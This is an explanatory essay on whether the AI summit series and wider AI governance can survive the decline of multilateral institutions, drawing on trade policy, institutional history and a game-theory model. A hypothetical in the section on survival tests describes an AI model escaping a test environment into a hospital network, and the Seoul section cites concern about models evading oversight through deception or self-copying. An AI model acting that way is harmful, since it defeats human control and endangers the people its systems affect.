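# Can international AI governance survive the breakdown of wider multilateral institutions?

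## The AI summits and the weakening of the wider order

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland plans a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each summit so far has produced a written declaration for governments to endorse. Over the same years, the rules and organisations through which states manage trade, health, climate and war have lost much of their influence over the strongest states, above all the United States. This matters for AI because the United States and China lead in the technology and hold most of the computing power behind it.

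### Four summits and their declarations

The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was small and had a narrow purpose. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts wanted to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Later hosts invited more people and covered a wider range of subjects. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at about 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. They see a clear move in the last two summits from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions.

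| Summit and date | Host | Official theme | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safe development of frontier AI | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 (leaders) and 27 (ministers), plus the EU on both texts | Yes, both texts | No, neither text |
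| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-organiser | Inclusive and sustainable AI for people and the planet | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | People, planet and progress | 89, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes |

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, and New Zealand joined a year later. The Seoul summit produced two texts, both included in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For Paris, the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 58 countries, though Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61. The New Delhi total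 grew after the summit. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Costa Rica and Guatemala. The United States and China have endorsed the same text at only two of the four summits.

A state that ratifies a treaty takes on a duty under international law, and the other parties have a legal complaint if it fails to perform that duty. States do not ratify summit declarations, no court hears disputes about them, and a government that disregards one breaks no law. Lawyers call written commitments that are not legally binding "soft law".

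The summit texts place few obligations on the governments that endorse them. At Bletchley, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate. In New Delhi they were even more cautious. They "take note" of a series of initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources that they describe as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". Officials also treat the texts as non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which records EU member governments' approval of the Paris statement, classifies it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The vote closed on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened.

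Governments can agree on soft law in months, where a treaty takes years, and a ministry can cite it at home when asking for money or staff. But soft law cannot stop a government that has changed its mind from abandoning it. Compliance depends on factors outside the text, such as reputation or the expectation of needing the other side's goodwill on another subject. If states stop caring about their record as partners, a declaration on AI should be among the first agreements to lose its force. One can also argue the reverse, because a text that never relied on courts loses nothing when they stop working, and a government that resents binding rules may be happy to sign a non-binding text.

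### Multilateral, small-group and bilateral

"The wider order" here means the multilateral part of international relations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles. These principles set out proper conduct for a class of actions, regardless of which states are involved. For example, under the most-favoured-nation rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that lowers its tariff on bicycles from one member must lower it for all members, with some exceptions such as free-trade areas.

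Bilateral cooperation is a deal between two states on terms that suit them both. Minilateral, or small-group, cooperation joins a few states that have chosen one another. Their rules may be strict, but outsiders have no claim to them. Multilateral cooperation is open to many states under shared rules. The AI summits are increasingly multilateral in attendance but much less so in substance, because they have set few rules that apply to everyone.

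### What has broken

The change is easiest to measure in trade. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced high tariffs on most of America's trading partners. *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (Krugman 2026) describes this as a break with 90 years of American policy aimed at expanding world trade. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, count more than 50 changes in US tariff policy since January 2025. They put the effective tariff rate (customs revenue divided by the value of imported goods) at 2.4 percent in 2024 and 7.7 percent in 2025, the highest since 1947, and estimate 7.2 percent for 2026.

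The slight fall resulted from a US Supreme Court ruling on 20 February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind the broadest tariffs gave the president no authority to impose them. The administration's temporary 10 percent tariff on nearly all trading partners took effect four days later. In July the administration replaced it with duties of 10 or 12.5 percent, after an investigation into forced labour that covered 60 trading partners. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2026), found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce and proposed a further round of duties.

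The proposed tariff rates show how far Washington has moved from a common rule. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) lists rates of 10 percent for Singapore, 15 for the EU and Japan, and 20 for China. India would pay 17 percent with a US trade agreement and up to 25 without one; the figures for Vietnam are 20 and 35. Each rate is bilateral and depends on a separate negotiation. Ten of the 14 economies had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States nine months earlier.

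Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also justified acting alone by arguing that leaders had recognised the problem of overcapacity since 2016, yet declarations at the G7, the G20 and the WTO had produced no meaningful change. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, replies that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve the problem. He may be right about the tariffs, but that does not settle whether Greer is right about declarations. Greer's complaint should worry anyone who relies on soft law, because a future American official could make the same one about AI.

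A country that objected to tariffs like these could once have taken its case to the WTO and expected a final ruling. WTO disputes go first to a panel, and the loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, and the body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that cannot be heard. The United States did this in January 2023, under President Joe Biden, after panels had found against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The WTO's appeal system had already stopped working when the AI summits began at Bletchley Park ten months later.

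The Trump administration has been leaving international bodies selectively. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Natorski notes is one of the models scholars have used for an international AI institution. It did not include the International Telecommunication Union, where governments and companies negotiate technical standards.

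The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 strained the UN Charter's rule against using force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authority of the Security Council. Russia and China hold vetoes in the Council, so the legal case for the war had to rest on self-defence, an exception that a powerful state can in practice interpret for itself. By 21 February, a week before the war began, all three states had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose opening invokes "welfare for all, happiness of all". That they were at war so soon afterwards suggests that endorsing such a text commits a government to little.

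The best-known description of the period comes from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who called it "a rupture, not a transition" in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He argued that the rules-based order had always been partly a fiction because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. Other states kept quiet, he said, because American power also gave them open sea lanes and a stable financial system. In his view, that bargain fails once great powers use trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He urged middle powers, which have real weight but do not dominate (in AI, countries such as Canada, France or India), to form coalitions issue by issue. On AI, he spoke of working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

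Carney had particular reason to think about coercion, and he has had more since his speech. *TPC Tariff Tracker* (McClelland and Wong, 2026) records that Trump banned certain Canadian imports on 8 September. Carney's speech also influenced the summits, since the Indian government, as Alanoca and Okolo describe, built much of its rhetoric in New Delhi around middle powers. India's approach only partly matched Carney's, because he was recommending cooperation among small groups of countries that trust one another, whereas India had invited everybody.

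### What still works

"Breakdown" is too strong a word for some of this. Importers have paid lower tariffs than the announcements suggested. *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who compared the official rate on each product with the duty importers paid. The official average in December 2025 was 25.7 percent, but the actual average was 12.4 percent. (Their figures are higher than the Tax Foundation's because they hold the mix of imports at its 2024 level and cover a single month.) Part of the gap comes from exemptions and shipping delays, and part from the North American trade agreement. Importers claimed the agreement's benefits on under half of goods from Canada and Mexico in 2024 and on nearly 90 percent by the end of 2025. *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* (Stevenson, 2026) reports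 that even the November proposals would generally respect the ceilings in existing trade deals.

Other states have carried on under the old rules or repaired them. In 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute appeals system at the WTO, which binds only those who join. Japan joined in 2023. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States. A treaty to protect the high seas came into force on 17 January 2026, ten days after Trump's memorandum. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told the same Davos meeting that she did not quite share Carney's view and preferred to talk of alternatives rather than rupture. Natorski accepts that the liberal order seems to be in decline but describes adaptation in AI governance: existing organisations have added AI to their agendas, governments have created new forums beside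 them, and states still make the decisions.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Carney's. The United States no longer accepts general rules where it can bargain country by country, and the main legal mechanism that might have obliged it to accept such rules in trade has stopped working. Much of the rest of the multilateral order continues, but this is less reassuring for AI than for most subjects. A high-seas treaty protects a good deal of ocean even if one large country stays out, but if American or Chinese developers did not follow common rules for frontier models, those rules would not cover many of the systems that prompted them.

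### Three tests of survival

Survival can mean three things here, and an institution can survive in one sense but not another. Continuity means that the body keeps meeting, publishing, and finding a host or a budget for the following year. Participation means that the great powers, here chiefly the United States and China, take part. Effect means that states or companies act differently because the body exists.

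Suppose that forty governments set up an AI Incident Office and promise to report serious accidents with AI systems to it. Delegates meet every spring, the staff publish an annual report, and the budget is approved each year without much argument. The office passes the test of continuity, and it passes the test of participation because Washington and Beijing both send delegates. In its third year, a developer finds that one of its models has got out of a test environment and into a hospital's network. The developer tells its own government, which tells nobody, and two other companies go on running the same kind of test with the same fault. The office has failed the test of effect, even though its meetings and accounts show no sign of a problem.

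Effect is also the hardest of the three to establish. A company that publishes a safety policy after a summit may have planned to publish it anyway, and a government may sign a promise to do what its own law already requires. Better evidence would be a release that a developer delayed because of a commitment, or a warning that one government gave a rival despite strong reasons to keep quiet. A meeting that is never held again may still have an effect if it leaves behind a testing laboratory or a law that lasts for decades.

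## How earlier institutions fared when the order around them failed

A breakdown in trade or security relations damages joint work on AI only if something links the two. A tariff, for example, does not by itself stop officials from two countries testing an AI model together. The history of older institutions shows several ways this damage can spread, but some institutions kept going through world wars and the worst years of the Cold War.

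### How failure spreads, and what stops it

Wider breakdown reaches an institution most directly through issue linkage, where cooperation on one subject depends on conduct in another. A government whose partner values access to its market can threaten to close that market if the partner breaks a security promise. Once tariffs are already up, that threat can no longer help enforce the promise. Linkage can also do direct harm when a government leaves useful talks to punish the other side for something unrelated.

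Officials cannot see whether a foreign government means to keep a promise about AI, so they judge by how well it has kept its other promises. A government that changes its tariffs every few weeks gives them reason to doubt its promises about AI, even if its AI officials are sincere.

Small bodies can also run out of people and money. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) describes a secretariat that nine states set up in 1902 to standardise drug names. Nobody objected to its work, but the First World War restricted travel and cut its funding, and its activities soon stopped.

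Distrust changes how governments judge an agreement. States that expect to stay at peace ask whether it leaves them better off, while those that think they may fight also ask whether it helps their rival more, because the rival could turn the difference into weapons. An agreement that would benefit both sides can fail for this reason alone. The fear is understandable in AI, where a lead may have military value.

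An institution can be more likely to survive if specialists can do its work without settling the political quarrel, as postal officials do when they agree on how to handle foreign letters. It can also help if the institution deals with a danger that both sides face and neither can remove alone. Low membership costs help too, because a government that wants to save money or show defiance then has less to gain by leaving.

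Technical work cannot always be separated from military rivalry, though. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also describes a European conference, founded in 1882, that set common standards for railway carriages and wagons. Because armies moved by rail, France and Germany competed for control of the conference. It formally survived the First World War and gained members, but it was practically deadlocked from 1914 and dissolved in 1938. Common methods for testing AI models could run into the same problem, because a test of whether a model can break into a computer network would also interest a military that wants to break into one.

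### A worked example

A simple game shows when cooperation on AI needs support from trade. Suppose two governments decide each year whether to keep an agreement to hold back on some dangerous use of AI. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

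Repetition can change this if each government keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then cheats forever. The outcome then depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A δ of 0.5 means a payoff next year counts half as much as the same payoff today. δ is low when leaders are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last.

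Call the payoff for mutual restraint R, for cheating alone T and for mutual cheating P. Restraint forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The same governments might also play a second game, over trade, where cheating is less tempting. If they link the two games, cheating in either ends cooperation in both, so a government that plans to cheat does best to cheat in both at once.

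| Game | Both restrain (R) | Cheat alone (T) | Both cheat (P) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Trade alone | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| AI and trade linked | 6 | 10 | 1 | 4/9, about 0.44 |
| AI alone, with a shared danger | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3/9, about 0.33 |

If δ = 0.5, restraint on AI alone is worth 6 and cheating is worth 7, so the agreement fails. When AI and trade are linked, restraint across both is worth 12 and cheating is worth 11, so the agreement holds. If trade cooperation then collapses for an unrelated reason, such as an election, the AI agreement fails too, although nothing about AI has changed.

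In the last row, only the payoff from mutual cheating changes. Suppose unrestrained AI competition is so dangerous that each side gets −3 a round when both cheat. Holding back alone must still be worse than −3, or the threat to retaliate forever would not be believable. At δ = 0.5, cheating is now worth only 3, against 6 for restraint, so the AI agreement survives without help from trade. Two governments that both expect a disaster can therefore cooperate on AI through a trade war, while two that expect only to lose a commercial lead may need trade to deter cheating.

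This result depends on each side noticing immediately when the other cheats. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 6 twice before retaliation starts, and the thresholds rise to the square roots of their old values, about 0.77 for AI alone and 0.58 with the shared danger. At δ = 0.5, cooperation then fails even with the shared danger. Slow discovery is a realistic worry because training an AI model is much harder to see from the air than building a missile silo.

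Linkage can also spread a breakdown from one issue to another. Suppose δ is 0.65, high enough for AI restraint to hold by itself, and domestic lobbying raises the reward for cheating on trade from 4 to 10. Trade cooperation then fails, since it would need a δ of 0.7. The AI agreement survives if governments have kept the two issues separate, but if they have linked them, both fail because the pair needs a δ of two-thirds.

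The model also has two identical players, whereas AI involves companies and many smaller states. Real governments make mistakes and forgive them, and permanent retaliation would turn one false alarm into a permanent breakdown. If cheating once in AI could win a decisive lead, there might be no later rounds in which to punish it. The payoffs are invented, so the game can show which quantities matter but not their actual values for Washington and Beijing.

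### The League of Nations and its labour office

The peace settlement of 1919 created both the League of Nations, which was supposed to prevent war, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which brought governments, employers and trade unions together to write labour standards. The ILO received its budget through the League, and both were based in Geneva. These formal ties should have made the ILO very vulnerable to the League's failure.

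In practice, governments treated the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO) separately. The United States never joined the League but joined the ILO in 1934. Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League but stayed in the ILO for several more years. In 1940, with Switzerland surrounded by the Axis powers, the ILO's American director, John Winant, moved a small part of its staff to Montreal. A conference in Philadelphia in 1944 gave the ILO a new statement of aims, and in 1946 it became the first specialised agency of the United Nations. The League dissolved in April 1946, after its membership had fallen from a peak of 58 states to 23 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*).

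The ILO had a task that could be separated from the League's, a supporter outside the League, and employees who could relocate. A group of the League's own economists also relocated in 1940, moving to Princeton. But the ILO's survival mostly meant that the organization continued to exist. Germany had left in 1933, and an office in Montreal could do little for workers in occupied Europe.

The League's disarmament conference had none of this protection. It opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about 60 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not League members. Participation was wider than in the League itself. The difficulty was that Germany demanded the same rights to arms as its neighbours, while France would not reduce its army without a guarantee of help if Germany attacked. The League could not offer a believable guarantee because it had failed to stop Japan's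 invasion of Manchuria in September 1931. Hitler took Germany out of the conference and the League in October 1933. Delegates kept meeting into 1934, but by then they had little left to negotiate.

These cases show several of the routes described above. The League's failure in Manchuria made promises in Europe less credible, and any country that reduced its army gave its neighbours a relative advantage. An agreement to limit frontier AI models would be more like the disarmament conference than the ILO, because states would be giving up something they might want in a war. Shared research on how to test the models is closer to the ILO's work.

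### Cooperation between enemies

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and deeply distrusted each other, yet they built several arrangements that lasted. This suggests that AI cooperation may not need healthy trade.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which began as a pair of teleprinter links. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets in the Mediterranean. The hotline cost little, required no trust in the other side's intentions and did not limit either side's weapons. The US-China incident channel of 2026, for warnings about serious AI incidents, descends from it.

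A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing was refusing contact to show displeasure, another case of issue linkage, and no technical improvement to the line would have helped.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other. They had been shadowing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. These meetings dealt with a narrow professional problem, and each navy could see how the other's ships behaved. The agreement remained in force as relations between the two governments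 worsened, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. However, it did not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked towards the same result in the campaign against smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed global eradication to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and Donald Henderson, an American, ran the intensified campaign from its start in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Few international efforts have been as effective. It helped that everyone wanted the disease gone, that neither side lost if the other benefited, and that a country without cases was easy to recognise.

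The same campaign shows how little such cooperation may spread to other areas. While Soviet factories were making vaccine for the WHO, the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons programme, described this after he emigrated in 1992. The two governments worked together against the virus in villages, but neither gained any control over what the other did with it in a laboratory. Today's governments could likewise share methods for testing AI models while racing to build military ones.

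The wider relationship did make a difference. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both the naval agreement and the first limits on strategic missiles during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. Good relations, or at least improving ones, may matter more for starting an arrangement than for keeping it. The Cold War was also a fairly stable contest between two experienced sides, and a period in which the rules themselves are changing may be harder to manage.

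The most recent warning is New START, a treaty in force from 2011 that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for one more year, but the two governments had not agreed on a replacement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

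New START ended even though nuclear war is about as clear a shared danger as exists. Its intrusive inspections gave Moscow something valuable to withhold over Ukraine, and because the treaty had a fixed end date, doing nothing was enough to end it. When Russia suspended the treaty, however, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Like the hotline and the naval agreement, this commitment required little of either side and mostly served to prevent accidents. Agreements that require a state to reveal or give up capabilities have depended much more on good relations between the parties.

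### How international organisations die or linger

Selected cases can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to look at whole populations of institutions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that of 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23 years. Each of the 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The study tested an assumption that many political scientists used to hold, that international organisations hardly ever disappear.

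She also classified how each one ended. A successor replaced 61 of the organisations, members dissolved 58, and 40 merged with or were absorbed by another body. Another 48 faded away, which she defined as more than ten years without activity, and only 4 reached the end of a fixed term. The cause is unknown for a few. So in nearly half of the cases, another organisation took over some of the work, as the United Nations did from the League.

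International organisations ceased to exist at much higher rates when the wider order failed. The rate was 25 percent in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 disappeared during the First World War or in the decade after it. These included 6 of 10 economic bodies and both security bodies, but only 2 of 19 technical ones. Nine of 12 European regional organisations disappeared, compared with 4 of 25 with global membership. The organisations that survived had, on average, twice as many members as those that did not. These numbers are small, and large membership may be as much a sign of success as a cause of it, but the technical bodies' advantage also appears in an analysis covering two centuries.

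In a follow-up study, *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of organisations ending, and that new, small and weakly centralised bodies were the most vulnerable. She gives the example of Germany's withdrawal in November 1936 from the commissions that managed the Elbe, Oder, Danube and Rhine. The first three commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission still operates. All four did similar work and suffered the same shock on the same day, so neither a technical task nor a shared enemy can fully explain why one survived.

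Staff size may partly explain which institutions survived. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. By the end, 89 were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had been absorbed into another body. They estimated that organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had about a quarter of the risk of death of smaller ones over the whole period, and about a ninth after 1945. Only four large organisations died, including the League. Treaty clauses meant to make an organisation flexible, such as rules for withdrawal or amendment, did not clearly help organisations survive.

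Two problems somewhat weaken the staff result. Governments give staff to organisations they value, and might have kept those organisations anyway. Exact staff numbers were also missing mainly for the organisations that failed. Debre and Dijkstra recorded an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, which could exaggerate the link between small size and failure.

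They also found no significant effect of war between members. This conflicts less with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding than it seems to. With only 36 deaths in the sample, their post-1945 estimate is compatible with war cutting the risk of death to a third or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Their measure also covers armed disputes among an organisation's own members, while hers reflects the general upheaval of a world war.

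The departure of a powerful member is a more pressing question in 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909 and found that, on average, a withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to die. The exit of a founding member did raise the risk. Exits by economically powerful states were associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed, the state returned, or the remaining members cooperated more closely. The United States was both a founder and an economic power in most of the bodies it has left, so these averages do not give a clear forecast. Even if an AI institution survived without the United States, that would be a limited success.

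An organisation can also keep operating while achieving very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 as alive, dead or "zombies". An organisation was dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. It was alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as a statistical model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. It was a zombie if it kept operating but its members traded less than predicted. About 52 percent of the sample were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

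The measure is crude, as Gray accepts, because members belong to several trade agreements at once and nobody can tell which agreement produced the trade. Still, there were almost four times as many zombie organisations as dead ones, which is a good reason not to treat an organisation's survival as evidence of its health. Living organisations tended to have staff with the authority to act and offices in cities where people wanted to work. Gray measured each city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. Zombies can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994 and met in full again in 2012, after the Arab Spring.

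### Applying this to a summit series

Most of these findings concern organisations with a charter and a permanent office. The AI summits have neither, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes ad hoc conferences. Gray warns that agreements without their own office need different criteria, because they cost nothing to maintain and so persist in a different way. The definition of death also fits the summits badly, because the series last met in February 2026 and under the ten-year rule nobody could record it as dead from disuse before 2036.

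*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) offers better comparisons. It catalogues 149 informal organisations, which hold recurring high-level meetings and state shared expectations in writing but have no treaty or secretariat. The AI summits fit this description fairly well. According to *The new terrain of global governance*, bodies founded on non-binding texts make up a third of all international organisations now operating. States use informal organisations for important matters too. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 percent of those they catalogued deal with security, compared with 4 percent of formal ones, and they suggest that governments choose informality where they most want to protect their freedom of action.

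They also call these bodies "remarkably durable". The G7 began in 1975 as a single meeting of leaders at Rambouillet, near Paris, and has met ever since, relying on a rotating chair and officials in each capital who prepare the meetings. It has lasted partly because it is free to drop members. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other members of what was then the G8 excluded it and kept meeting. An AI forum could also continue after dropping China or losing the United States, but with reduced participation.

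The durability finding probably overstates how long informal bodies last. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their list may favour bodies established enough to leave records. A series of meetings that lapsed after the second is easy to miss, whereas a defunct treaty organisation leaves a treaty behind. The AI summits are also only three years old, an age at which formal organisations are still at high risk of failing, and they have no staff who could do what Winant's did in 1940. They depend on a government offering to host the next one.

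*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) offers a more usable method for judging a young series of summits. It compares an institution's outputs and meetings, including summits, with those of its own recent past. Gray classes an institution as stagnating if it keeps meeting while its outputs fall. She does not treat this as necessarily bad, since a quiet period can preserve contacts and expertise until governments want them again. Her example is the organisation that coordinated American aid to Western Europe after 1948. It lost its main purpose when the aid ran out, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

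Four AI summits under four hosts provide a short baseline, and Gray's method measures activity. She says that judging an institution's effectiveness requires separate criteria. For trade organisations, she could compare actual trade with predicted trade, but nobody has a comparable prediction of how AI developers would have behaved without the summits.

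## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China and the European Union endorsed the same text on the dangers of advanced AI. Two weeks earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China. The British hosts got the signatures by choosing a subject separate from the dispute over chips and by admitting China to only part of the meeting.

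### The dispute over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023, and his decision to invite China drew opposition within his own party. In September newspapers reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Shortly before the summit Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control, and that nobody could expect it to keep to an agreement given its attitude to international law. She wanted Britain to work with its allies first.

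Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that a serious strategy for AI had to include at least an attempt to engage every leading AI power.

Truss was judging China's promises on AI by its record on other promises. That is reasonable when a government is about to rely on a promise, but Britain was not going to rely on the declaration, so it would be no worse off if China ignored it and would gain little if China honoured it.

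Sunak gave each side of the argument something. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the first day with ministers from the other countries. The second day included sessions for what the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes as "like-minded countries", meaning democracies. At those sessions, ten countries and the EU, but not China, reached an agreement with companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Out-Law News reports that government agencies were expected to test new models before and after release under the agreement.

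At Bletchley, a wide group that included China agreed on a description of the problem, and a small group without China agreed on a response. The small group's arrangement started slowly. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico found in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release.

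The narrow subject made China's signature easier to get. Delegates discussed what might go wrong with frontier models and left out chips, trade and military AI. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen threatens Beijing as much as Washington, whereas any limit on military AI would have raised the question of which side lost more. It also helped that only 28 countries had to agree on a text, rather than 90. The hosts published the declaration on the first day, so delegations must have agreed on most of the wording before they arrived.

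### What the declaration commits states to

In the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published in full, Western governments could point to "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI and human rights, while developing countries could point to the digital divide and the UN's development goals. The governments also agreed that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China had not jointly endorsed such a blunt statement about AI before.

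The governments then set themselves two tasks. One was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to an international scientific report and encouraged the founding of national safety institutes. The other was to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each government would write its own. The governments added that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and laws, and that they would collaborate "as appropriate". China and the United States could both endorse this wording without changing any of their rules.

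The signatories asked even less of companies. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but only in ways that suit the context.

In the declaration, no government promised to test a model, report an accident, admit inspectors or pay for anything. The declaration does not define an unacceptable level of risk or create an office to track what governments do. It does not mention military AI, although armed forces were among the most likely early users of the technology. The only future action it gives a date for is another meeting, which the governments looked forward to holding in 2024.

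### Two texts in Seoul

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "mini summit" with lower attendance and a wider agenda than Bletchley. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. Each group issued its own statement.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same ten had agreed on model testing at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders pledged to promote "democratic values", a phrase absent from the Bletchley Declaration, and backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. China would have found this text hard to endorse, but it had no occasion to refuse because,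 as CSIS notes, it was invited only to the ministerial meeting at each summit.

China's absence from the second text is harder to explain, because China attended the ministers' sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, but this appears to be a mistake. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU, but not China, and the Japanese ministry's list of endorsers matches it.

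The ministers in Seoul went further than their colleagues at Bletchley. They described two kinds of severe risk in some detail: models that give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of such models. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The Chinese government may have disliked outsiders evaluating Chinese models, or other governments helping to define what counts as too dangerous.

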